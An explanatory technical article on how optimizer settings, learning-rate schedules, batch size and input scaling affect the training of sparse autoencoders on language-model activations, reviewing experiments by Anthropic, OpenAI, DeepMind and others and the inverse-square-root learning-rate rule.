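# Optimizer settings and hyperparameter sensitivity of sparse autoencoders

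## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and what the optimizer settings control

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers train them on language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, in the hope that each direction will respond to only one. The result depends on the learning rate and its schedule, the optimizer's constants, the batch size and the number of training tokens, as well as on the data and architecture. A poor choice of these settings can leave the reconstruction inaccurate or much of the dictionary unused.

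### Encoder, decoder and loss

The input is a vector x of d numbers, which the researcher records at one layer of the language model while it processes one token (a word or a piece of a word). In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many of the experiments use, d is 768. The autoencoder has n latents, usually many times more than d. Each has an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that it writes. The encoder turns x into n activations z, most of them zero, and the decoder turns z back into an estimate x̂ of the input:

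z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The rows of W_enc are the encoder directions, the columns of W_dec are the decoder directions, and b_enc and b_dec are biases. The function σ decides which latents are active. In the oldest of the designs below, σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

averaged over tokens. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, rewards small activations, and λ sets the balance. The formula has a loophole: halving every activation and doubling every decoder column leaves x̂ unchanged and halves the penalty. Most teams close it by rescaling the decoder columns to length 1 after each step. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe another remedy, which multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column.

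Five architectures appear in the experiments:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty: a latent is active whenever its encoder output, the pre-activation, is positive. The penalty also shrinks the activations that ought to be large. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the simplest case: with one latent, a target of 1 and λ = 1, the loss (1 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 1/2.
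- Gated, from the same paper: one path decides whether a latent is active and a second path estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty falls on the first path only.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (2024): each latent has a learned threshold, and pre-activations below it become zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on OpenAI's models: the k largest pre-activations on each token survive, and no sparsity penalty is necessary.
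- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*: the B·k largest values across a batch of B tokens survive, so one token may have more active latents than another. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

### Adam and its settings

Nearly everyone trains these networks with Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). For every parameter w it stores two running averages, one of the gradient g (the slope of the loss with respect to w, averaged over the batch) and one of its square. At step t the update is:

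mₜ = β1·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1)·gₜ

vₜ = β2·vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2)·gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β1ᵗ),  v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β2ᵗ)

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η·m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The third line is the bias correction, which is needed because both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives an example in which the gradient always equals b. With the usual β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the averages after one step are 0.1b and 0.001b², and an uncorrected first step would be about 3.2 times too long. The correction makes them exactly b and b² from the first step. Without it, the average of squares would need on the order of 1,000 steps to settle.

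The learning rate η is roughly the farthest a parameter can move in one step. The ratio m̂/√v̂ is close to 1 or −1 when successive gradients agree and close to 0 when they cancel out. Multiplying every gradient by 100 doesn't change the ratio, so the length of a step depends on η and on how consistent the gradients are, and hardly at all on their size.

β1 sets how many past gradients count towards the direction of a step, about 1/(1 − β1) of them: ten at 0.9, and only the current one at 0, the value that Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose for their JumpReLU runs. β2 does the same for the squares, with a memory of about 1,000 steps at 0.999 and 100 at 0.99. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. It has a side effect where gradients are tiny: a parameter with √v̂ equal to ε takes steps half as long as it otherwise would.

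Warmup keeps the first steps short while the two averages are still based on only a few batches. Decay shortens the last steps so that the parameters can settle instead of jumping back and forth around a good value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised the learning rate from a tenth of its final value over the first 1,000 steps. Anthropic lowers it linearly to zero over the last 20% of training, while Gao and colleagues held it constant. In *Training SAEs*, a guide for practitioners, Stevens combines a linear warmup with a cosine decay over the rest of the run, and finds no consensus on the β values. Anthropic also warms up the sparsity coefficient λ, raising it from zero over the first 5% of steps.

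The number of training tokens is the batch size times the number of steps. A larger batch reduces gradient noise but leaves fewer steps for the same data, and beyond the critical batch size, further increases barely reduce the number of steps needed. The JumpReLU runs used 8 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, or about 1.95 million steps. At the 131,072 tokens per batch that Gao and colleagues preferred, the same data would give about 61,000 steps. Because η limits the size of each step, the parameters could then move only 1/32 as far in total at the same η, so a published learning rate is of little use without the batch size.

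### How often a latent receives a gradient

In a sparse autoencoder, unlike an ordinary network, most parameters receive no gradient from most tokens. The gradient of the squared error with respect to dᵢ, the decoder direction of latent i, is −2zᵢe, where e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. This gradient is zero whenever the latent is inactive. The gradient for the encoder direction is −2(dᵢ·e)(x − b_dec) on tokens where the latent is active, and zero elsewhere. JumpReLU thresholds are a partial exception because they receive an approximate gradient from tokens whose pre-activation lies within a narrow window on either side of the threshold.

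With k latents active per token, an average latent is active on a fraction k/n of tokens, or B·k/n times per batch. For k = 32 the counts are:

| Dictionary width n | Active on one token in | Batch of 4,096 tokens | Batch of 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1,024 | 4 times per batch | 128 times per batch |
| 1,048,576 | 32,768 | once in 8 batches | 4 times per batch |
| 16,777,216 | 524,288 | once in 128 batches | once in 4 batches |

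At the middle width and the smaller batch, an average latent gets no reconstruction gradient on roughly seven steps out of eight, while Adam's averages for it keep decaying. When a gradient arrives, it comes from one token, which has a weight of 1/4,096 because the code averages over the whole batch. Most latents fire less often than the average. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of the firing rate follows an approximately Gaussian distribution, so a minority of frequent latents raises the mean well above the typical rate.

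A latent is dead if no token activates it. It gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss and is unlikely to recover by itself. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in ablations without countermeasures. One remedy is resampling, which gives dead latents new weights. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents, typically 512 at a time, to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

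### The scale of the inputs

Learning rates are comparable only if the input vectors have similar lengths, and the main research groups scale their inputs differently. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI subtract from each vector the mean of its own entries and scale it to length 1. Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the average length is √d, as Stevens also recommends. The JumpReLU runs used a mean squared length of 1. For d = 768, Anthropic's inputs are on average about 28 times as long as OpenAI's.

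If every input is scaled up by a factor of c, the best encoder and decoder weights of a TopK autoencoder with unit-length decoder columns stay the same, but the biases must grow by a factor of c, as must the thresholds in a JumpReLU model. Adam's steps do not grow with them, because its update cancels the scale of the gradients. At the same learning rate η, the biases therefore move c times more slowly relative to the distance they must cover. Gao and colleagues note that exact invariance would require the learning rate for the decoder bias b_dec to be proportional to the input length, although in practice they could vary that rate over an extremely wide range with little harm.

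Multiplying the activations by c multiplies the squared error by c² but the L1 penalty only by c, so λ must also be multiplied by c to exert the same pressure. Anthropic's default of λ = 5 would correspond to about 0.18 for activations of unit length with d = 768. The same conversion divides the weight gradients by 768, so an ε that was negligible before may no longer be. Anthropic also leaves the decoder columns free and suggests starting them at a length of about 0.1, where a step of given η is a relative change ten times as large as it would be for a column of length 1. Its default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is close to the 7 × 10⁻⁵ of the JumpReLU runs, but the two rates apply to differently scaled problems.

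Scaling each vector separately also changes which tokens dominate the loss. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first position of a text has a norm more than ten times that of the others. Its squared error can therefore weigh over a hundred times as much when all activations are scaled by the same constant. OpenAI's convention gives it the same weight as any other token.

### Measuring the result

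Normalized MSE is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Lowering one tends to raise the other, so results should report both. In one of Anthropic's small models, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 99.6 to 20.1 and raised normalized MSE from 0.031 to 0.131.

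A latent is usually considered dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. This test is looser for narrow dictionaries than for wide ones because their latents fire more often on average. At k = 32, an average latent fires nearly 9,800 times in 10 million tokens if the dictionary has 32,768 latents, but only 19 times if it has 16.8 million.

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction x̂ takes the place of x inside it. Writing CE for the model's average prediction loss,

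loss recovered = 1 − (CE with x̂ − CE with x) / (CE with zeros − CE with x)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an all-zero vector scores 0%. Mediocre reconstructions also score well, because replacing the activations with zeros damages the model so badly. The 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this formula, but with it in place, the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Some papers avoid this problem by reporting the plain increase in loss instead.

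Agreement between seeds measures whether two runs that differ only in their random initialization find the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of latents were shared in a dictionary of 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% in one of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and estimated for each latent the probability that a similar decoder direction reappears in another run. The mean was about 0.75. The two results do not contradict each other,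 because they come from different models and widths and the later test ignores the encoder. Both tests count every latent equally, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that almost never reappear fire less often and contribute little to the reconstruction.

None of these numbers directly measures whether the latents are useful for understanding the language model, which is the purpose of training them. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could hold a separate direction for every possible input and reconstruct perfectly while revealing no structure. They therefore consider it unfair to compare MSE between dictionaries of different widths, since a wider one reaches a low error more easily. In their tests of the latents themselves, raising k made latents harder to explain by simple text patterns but improved the match with known concepts such as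 sentiment, until k came close to d and latents began to fire on a large share of tokens.

The dictionary can also change while the loss stays nearly the same. Anthropic reports cases in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. For comparison, Anthropic was generally keen to adopt any change that consistently lowered the loss by 1%.

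## Warmup, decay and Adam's momentum in experiments on small models

### Conmy's ranking on a one-layer transformer

In late 2023, Arthur Conmy trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model and guessed which parts of the training recipe mattered most. He ranked dictionary width first and resampling of dead latents second. His third choice was temporarily lowering the learning rate at the start of training and after each resampling, and his fourth was the learning rate itself. He put shuffling the training data last, with a question mark. He judged every run by L0 and loss recovered because interpretability is much harder to measure.

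The runs used batches of 4,096 tokens, and most stopped after 245 million tokens, or about 60,000 steps. Their setup was adapted from Anthropic's original recipe, which called for 20 billion tokens.

The evidence varies considerably between ranks. For width, Conmy relied mainly on Anthropic's published results, in which wider dictionaries gave a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. For resampling, he had his own curves from a run that resampled at steps 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, although a run of typical length reached only the first two. Loss recovered rose sharply each time, while L0 shot up and then fell back to slightly above its earlier level. On several dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, he also compared giving resampled latents fresh random weights with a version of Anthropic's method, which points them at inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Random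 weights lowered L0 slightly but reduced loss recovered a lot.

The learning rate began at a tenth of its normal value and rose to the full value along a cosine curve over 1,000 steps. After each resampling it dropped to a tenth and rose again in the same way. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained with these warmups recovered noticeably more loss than dictionaries trained without them, and Conmy repeated the comparison at 65,000 latents. The runs without warmup had trained for longer, so a shortage of training cannot explain their worse results. But Conmy switched the initial warmup and the later ones on and off together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

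His evidence on the learning rate is weaker. Latents died more slowly at lower rates, but those runs seemed to settle at a higher L0 without recovering more loss. He therefore kept 1.2 × 10⁻³, slightly above the 10⁻³ Anthropic used at the time. He had little confidence in this choice because the differences looked small and he had stopped the runs very early.

Conmy normally shuffled activations in a buffer of 524,288 tokens so that neighbouring tokens from one text would not end up in the same batch. Surprisingly, three runs without the buffer did better than the shuffled ones, and no other run beat them on both L0 and loss recovered. Conmy still did not recommend dropping the buffer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that shuffling was important on Pythia 2.8B, a larger model. Text length may explain the difference. Conmy had cut his texts to 128 tokens, so even an unshuffled batch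 of 4,096 tokens drew on 32 texts. The Pythia texts had 2,048 tokens, so an unshuffled batch would have contained only two.

### Re-warming after resampling

The Gated paper, from Google DeepMind, applied the third item on Conmy's list to larger models. After each resampling, Rajamanoharan and colleagues cut the learning rate to 0.1 times its normal value and raised it back along a cosine curve over the next 1,000 steps. They set β1 to 0 and β2 to 0.999. With 4,096 tokens per batch, they trained for 300,000 steps (1.2 billion tokens) on Conmy's one-layer model and on Gemma 7B, and for 400,000 steps (1.6 billion tokens) on Pythia 2.8B. The loss curves flattened after just over a billion tokens, and by then resampling had generally stopped helping. Conmy's runs were a quarter of that length and may have ended too soon to show which differences would last.

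The team did not test the re-warming separately, so Conmy's comparison remains the direct evidence for it. They did report that resampling complicates such tests. It raised both L0 and loss recovered, as Conmy had seen, so the sparsity coefficient λ no longer determined L0 by itself. A change in the learning rate could also act indirectly, by changing how many latents died and had to be resampled.

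They also could not predict which runs would end up with many dead latents. Their results for ordinary ReLU autoencoders with 196,608 latents on Gemma 7B include pairs of runs that share a layer and a λ but differ in learning rate. At layer 13, with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, the share of live latents was 26% at a learning rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 65% at 10⁻³. At layer 20, with λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵, it was 36% at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one. The second pair fits Conmy's observation that low learning rates protect latents, but the first contradicts it. Because the differences are so large and go in opposite directions, a single run at each setting is weak evidence about the effect of the learning rate.

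Later recipes no longer needed to re-warm the learning rate. The settings that Anthropic published in 2024 on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, omit resampling because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI revived dead latents continuously with their auxiliary loss, so their TopK runs had no sudden replacement of weights to recover from. DeepMind's later JumpReLU runs still use warmup at the start of training, but the evidence for this warmup alone is weaker than its wide use suggests, since Conmy never tested it separately.

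### The origin of β1 = 0

Rajamanoharan and colleagues set β1 = 0, which switches off Adam's momentum, following Anthropic's February 2024 research update. They reported that they too had found it a slight improvement, but gave no figures.

The best-known note in that update, on dying features, is not the source. In it Anthropic set out to explain a large group of latents that almost never fired and took up most of the capacity of very wide dictionaries. A replication by Neel Nanda had shown that the encoder directions of these latents were nearly parallel, and that the shared direction reappeared across random seeds, while their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic traced the shared direction to a small number of neurons in the language model that are weakly active on all the data. The proposed history runs like this:

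1. A latent never finds a useful decoder direction, so whenever it fires, the gradient pushes its activation down.
2. Its encoder weights on most neurons shrink towards zero.
3. The weakly active neurons supply an almost constant input, because the encoder first subtracts the decoder bias. Weights of the opposite sign on these neurons then act as an extra negative bias, and the latent all but falls silent.

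According to the note, the L1 penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction. The note does not mention β1. If its explanation is right, that is a reason to introduce the penalty slowly, as Anthropic's later recipe does by raising λ from zero. Some support comes from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features. Their L1 autoencoders had no problem with dead latents as long as λ rose linearly at the start of training, which they did over the first third.

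β1 = 0 more likely comes from another note in the same update, which lists small improvements to dictionary learning. Anthropic later added a notice above that list to say that its views on β1 had changed and to refer readers to its March 2024 update. In that update, Anthropic explained that several of its earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference after it fixed bugs and made other changes that lowered the training loss. The recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses β1 = 0.9 again.

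By the time the Gated paper appeared in April 2024, Anthropic had already withdrawn the advice that the paper cited. This does not refute DeepMind's own observation, which came from different code and a recipe with resampling. Anthropic said only that the benefit of β1 = 0 had disappeared once other things were fixed, not that the setting did harm. Ghost grads, an auxiliary loss that Anthropic designed to give dead latents a gradient, had a similar history. They greatly improved results on one-layer models but made little difference in the first experiments on larger ones. A bug had also applied them to every latent at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the loss worse. Slight gains on a small model can easily depend on bugs or other settings.

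Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also found no major benefit from tuning Adam's momentum constants. They used β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999 but did not publish the other values they tried. These results give a team that starts from Adam's usual constants little reason to change β1.

### What Adam does to a latent that rarely fires

Momentum could still plausibly cause problems in a sparse autoencoder. When a latent fires, its gradient enters Adam's running average, so the optimizer keeps moving the latent's weights during later batches in which it doesn't fire. The size of this effect is derived below from the update rule under simplifying assumptions, not measured.

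Take a latent that has been silent for so long that both of Adam's averages for its weights are practically zero. Assume also that the run is old enough for the bias correction to have faded and that ε is negligible. The latent now fires in one batch, one of its weights receives a gradient g, and silence returns. After j further steps the averages are

m = (1 − β1)·β1ʲ·g

v = (1 − β2)·β2ʲ·g²

Dividing m by √v cancels the size of g, so the length of each step is

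η · (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) · (β1/√β2)ʲ

and the sum over all the steps is

total movement = η/√(1 − β2) · (1 − β1)/(1 − β1/√β2)

The second factor equals 1 when β1 = 0. When β1 = 0.9, it is about 1.005 for β2 = 0.999 and 1.05 for β2 = 0.99. The total is therefore about η/√(1 − β2), which is 32η for β2 = 0.999 and 10η for β2 = 0.99.

The weight ends up in almost the same place whether β1 is 0 or 0.9, but with β1 = 0 it moves the whole distance in one step. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the first step is about 3.2η, and the weight covers half of the distance within 7 steps and nine tenths within 22. Nearly all of this movement happens while the latent is inactive.

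This is a large change to a latent from a single batch. Each of the d weights in a decoder column moves by 32η, so the column moves by 32η√d. For d = 768 and η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the learning rate of DeepMind's Gated runs, that is 0.26, which would turn a column of length 1 by up to 15 degrees, possibly because of a single token.

Most latents do not wait so long between firings. If a latent fires once every T batches and receives the same gradient each time, the average of squares never empties completely. With β1 = 0, the movement per firing is then η·√((1 − β2ᵀ)/(1 − β2)):

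| Latent fires once in | Movement per firing, β2 = 0.999 | Movement per firing, β2 = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| every batch | 1η | 1η |
| 8 batches | 2.8η | 2.8η |
| 128 batches | 11η | 8.5η |
| 1,000 batches | 25η | 10η |
| first firing after a very long silence | 32η | 10η |

At β2 = 0.999, the movement per firing grows roughly with the square root of T, for T up to a few hundred batches. Adam therefore partly makes up for rare firing. A latent that fires in one batch out of 128 moves about a twelfth as far as a constantly active one. With plain gradient descent and equal gradients, it would move only 1/128 as far. However, the rare latent moves in a few large jumps, each based on very little data. Lowering β2 to 0.99 limits the jumps but makes little difference to latents that fire more often than about once in 100 batches.

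By this derivation, β1 matters less than β2 for rare latents, because it changes when their weights move but hardly changes how far. β1 could still matter for latents that fire every few batches, where momentum averages several gradients and cancels part of their noise. That is usually an argument for β1 = 0.9. The derivation does not predict the slight improvement that DeepMind saw with β1 = 0.

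In a dictionary of 131,072 latents with an L0 of 32, an average latent fires once per batch at DeepMind's batch size of 4,096 tokens, and the many latents that fire less often than average are inactive in a large share of batches. At OpenAI's batch size of 131,072 tokens, the average latent fires 32 times per batch and receives a gradient at practically every step. Adam's running averages would then seldom have to carry over steps in which a latent doesn't fire, except in the very widest dictionaries, so a null result in OpenAI's setting is weak evidence about small batches.

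Resampled latents start with Adam averages at or near zero, either because the code resets them or because the latents have been dead for thousands of steps. The bias correction that protects new weights at the start of a run does not help, because its step counter is shared across the whole weight matrix and is already large. Suppose a resampled latent fires in every batch and its gradient is the same each time. With β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999, its first step is 32η, its tenth is 10η and its hundredth is still 3.2η. With β1 = 0.9, the steps start at 3.2η and peak at about 6.6η after a dozen batches.

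Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduces the first of these, 32η, to 3.2η. The 1,000-step climb also matches the time that the average of squared gradients needs to build up at β2 = 0.999. This may explain why Conmy saw a benefit from warmup, and it suggests that the cut matters most when β1 is 0, the combination that DeepMind used. One could instead shorten the steps of the new latents alone, since the common schedule also slows down thousands of healthy latents.

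### Lowering the rate towards the end

The laboratories differ more on decay. Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules, found no consistent improvement in the number of tokens needed to reach convergence, and used no decay. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe still decayed the learning rate over the last 20% of training, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso decayed it linearly to zero over the final third.

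The disagreement comes partly from what is measured. Tokens to convergence measures speed, and a lower learning rate slows the parameters down. Decay should improve the loss at the end of a run of fixed length, which is the relevant case for Anthropic because it fixes the number of steps in advance. Compared with keeping the full rate throughout, linear decay only modestly reduces the distance the parameters can travel, by 10% if it covers the last 20% of the run and by 17% if it covers the last third.

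In all their experiments at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues also kept an exponential moving average of the autoencoder's weights, with a coefficient of 0.999, which averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. This removes much of the jitter that learning-rate decay is meant to remove. They found that it let them use slightly higher learning rates and made the result a little less sensitive to the exact rate. Because they tested decay only with averaged weights, a team that trains without averaging cannot infer from their result that decay is useless.

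Gao and colleagues made one observation in favour of decay, which they called anecdotal. When they lowered the learning rate of an autoencoder that had been training with a limited compute budget in mind, the number of dead latents fell. The derivation above makes this plausible, because the jumps of rare latents are proportional to η, and smaller jumps are less likely to move a latent to where no token activates it. Meanwhile, the auxiliary loss can keep reviving latents that died earlier. But in the same paper's tests of remedies for dead latents, their number generally fell during training anyway, after an early spike. Without a second run that continued at the old rate, we cannot separate the effect of decay from that of more training.

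*SynthSAEBench* partially tests whether decay is enough to prevent dead latents. Its data imitate the activations of a language model with d = 768 but are generated from 16,384 known features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could check directly whether a latent had found a real feature. They trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples in batches of 1,024. All of them used β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ that declined over the last 65,000 of about 195,000 steps. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK autoencoders still ended with dead latents despite the decay and an auxiliary loss. Matryoshka autoencoders, a variant in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the input on its own, ended with more. Many of these latents fired occasionally, but far too rarely to count as alive, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpreted as a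 sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

Every run followed the same schedule, so the benchmark results do not isolate the effect of decay. Testing it would take little compute. One run takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU, and for most architectures the results of five random seeds were so close that the spread was invisible on the plots. Five runs with decay and five without would take about three hours, and a similar test of β1 would take the same time.

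Latents would have to fire less often for such a test to provide evidence about stretches in which a latent does not fire. With 4,096 latents, an L0 of 25 and 1,024 samples per batch, the average latent fires about six times per batch. Users of the benchmark can lower the firing probabilities of all features by a common factor, and smaller batches would have a similar effect.

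## OpenAI's sweep across dictionary widths and the inverse square root rule

A learning rate that works for 16,000 latents may fail for 16 million, and tuning by trial and error at the larger size takes too much compute. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tuned the rate on small dictionaries and extrapolated the trend to large ones. Their sweep produced the rule that the learning rate should be proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents. At least two software libraries now apply this rule by default.

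### Two goals for a training run

The best learning rate depends on when the researcher intends to stop. Gao and colleagues distinguish two goals:

- L(C) is the lowest reconstruction error reachable with a compute budget C. The researcher chooses the width and the stopping point to get the most out of the budget, whether or not the error has levelled off.
- L(N) is the error of a dictionary of a given width after training to convergence, which means until the error has settled to within a small tolerance. It shows how well the training method can do at that width if compute is no object. (N is the number of latents, n in the notation used here.)

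For TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, the team fitted both as formulas for normalized MSE. With C as a fraction of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-4, the first is

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

although the smallest models lie off this curve. The exponent is so small that halving the second term would take about 3,800 times as much compute. The formula for L(N) also depends on k. At k = 32 it reduces to roughly

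L(N) = 0.20 + 1.49 · n^(−0.163)

which gives 0.51 for 16,384 latents and 0.45 for 65,536. Quadrupling the width therefore gains only about 0.06. A learning rate that suited one width and not the other could easily distort a difference of that size, so anyone who wants to compare widths needs a rule for adjusting the rate.

Gao and colleagues call the first goal arguably unprincipled for autoencoders, because researchers want the latents, not the reconstructions. In practice they would train on a number of tokens between the amounts the two goals require. Training their 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence would have taken too much compute, so the largest dictionary in the paper does not test any rule about L(N).

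### The sweep

In the central experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of latents together. Their plot, as published at ICLR 2025, shows seven runs at each of six widths, doubling from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, on a learning-rate axis from 10⁻⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻³. Each point is labeled with the number of tokens the run needed to converge, which ranges from 0.6 billion to 7.9 billion. In the slowest series, this number fell from 7.9 billion at one end of the sweep to 2.0 billion at the other, which fits the expectation that lower learning rates take longer.

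The team drew two conclusions:

- The largest learning rate that converges is proportional to 1/√n.
- The best learning rate for L(N) is about four times smaller than the best one for L(C).

The first conclusion is about an upper limit on the learning rate, and it applies to the best rate only if the best rate stays a fixed fraction of that limit as the dictionary gets wider. The team also fit separate power laws for the learning rate, the error and the number of tokens, averaged over several values of k, for GPT-2 small and GPT-4. But they warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the learning-rate sweeps were coarse and the number of tokens depends on the learning rate.

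The coarse spacing of the learning rates limits how precisely the sweep can determine the exponent. If neighbouring rates differ by a factor of two, which is about what seven runs on this axis allow, the true limit at each width lies between the highest rate that worked and the next one up. The width doubles five times from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, so the rule predicts that the limit halves 2.5 times. With an error of up to one halving, the two end points alone are compatible with roughly 1.5 to 3.5 halvings, or an exponent between 0.3 and 0.7. The four widths in between narrow this range, so the sweep is reasonable evidence against a constant limit and against one proportional to 1/n, but much weaker evidence that the exponent is exactly one half.

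The exponent matters more the further the rule is extrapolated. Going from 65,536 latents to 16.8 million takes another eight doublings, which lower the learning rate by a factor of 16 with an exponent of 0.5, 5 with an exponent of 0.3 and 49 with an exponent of 0.7. The extrapolated rate could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of three.

The factor of four between the two goals may come from the jitter that learning-rate decay is meant to remove. Jitter hardly matters in a short run, because the weights are still far from a good value and a high rate gets them closer. In a run to convergence at a constant rate, jitter limits how far the error can fall, and a lower rate reduces the jitter. If this is right, using decay should shrink the gap.

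Under the inverse square root rule, a fourfold change in learning rate corresponds to a 16-fold change in width. Someone who takes the best L(C) rate for 65,536 latents and then trains to convergence is using four times the rate that would suit a short run with about a million latents. A learning rate is therefore hard to reuse without knowing how long the original training run was.

### The rule as a software default

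The rule says how to change a learning rate but does not supply one to start from. The open-source library dictionary_learning, which many researchers use to train sparse autoencoders, adds a starting point of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 16,384 latents. The code that Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, released with their work on image models contains a copy of the library. If the user of its BatchTopK trainer does not choose a learning rate, the program computes

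η = 2 × 10⁻⁴ / √(n / 16,384)

and a comment in the code attributes the scaling to OpenAI's plot. The table gives the resulting rates, next to those that would follow if the learning rate grew with √n instead.

| Latents | Rate proportional to 1/√n | Rate proportional to √n | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 65,536 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 |
| 1,048,576 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 64 |
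| 16,777,216 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻³ | 1,024 |

The library's two trainers for Gated autoencoders don't use the rule. Their default learning rates are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, regardless of width. This is defensible because the scaling results in OpenAI's paper are for TopK autoencoders. For their ReLU and Gated baselines, Gao and colleagues tried several fixed rates, each double the previous one.

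The starting value of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 16,384 latents has less support than the inverse square root rule. OpenAI's paper does not recommend that value, and it lies near the bottom of the range in the sweep. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread also gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ as a reasonable default, but for inputs with an average length of √d. The library scales its inputs to a mean squared length of 1, which is close to OpenAI's convention, so the agreement with Anthropic's value means little. A comment in the library's code describes this input scaling as very helpful for transferring settings between layers and models, and suggests a length of √d if the transfer fails.

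It is also unclear which of OpenAI's two goals the default serves. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* recommends BatchTopK as a good default and describes a typical use of the library, in which six dictionaries with about 16,000 latents each are trained on Gemma 2 2B for 200 million tokens at a cost of about $1.20. The rule changes nothing at that width, because it scales from there. Such a run uses fewer tokens than any in OpenAI's sweep, but with batches of 4,096 tokens it would take about 49,000 steps. That is comparable to one of OpenAI's longest runs, which takes about 60,000 steps to train on 7.9 billion tokens at OpenAI's usual batch size.

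A second library, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, also scales its default learning rate with the inverse square root of the number of latents, according to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*. The documentation does not give the starting value. The library trains autoencoders at several places in a language model in one run and makes each dictionary a fixed multiple of the width of the activations there, so dictionaries of different sizes get different learning rates. The default matters more here than in most libraries because the program recomputes the language model's activations for every run, which makes trying several rates slower.

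### The rule upside down

In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) gives the opposite rule, writing that he tuned his learning rates on the suggestion by Gao and colleagues that the rate "scales like √n". Their paper doesn't suggest this. He may have left out the word "inverse", but he doesn't list his learning rates, so we cannot tell which version he used.

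The mistake would have had a limited effect in his experiments. He trained on GPT-2 small with dictionaries 4 to 32 times as wide as the activations, or 3,072 to 24,576 latents. Over that range, the correct rule lowers the learning rate by a factor of 2.8 and the inverted rule raises it by the same factor, so the two differ by a factor of eight at most. His results don't test either version of the rule, because he did not run extensive sweeps and he kept the share of active latents at 0.8%, so k grew with the width.

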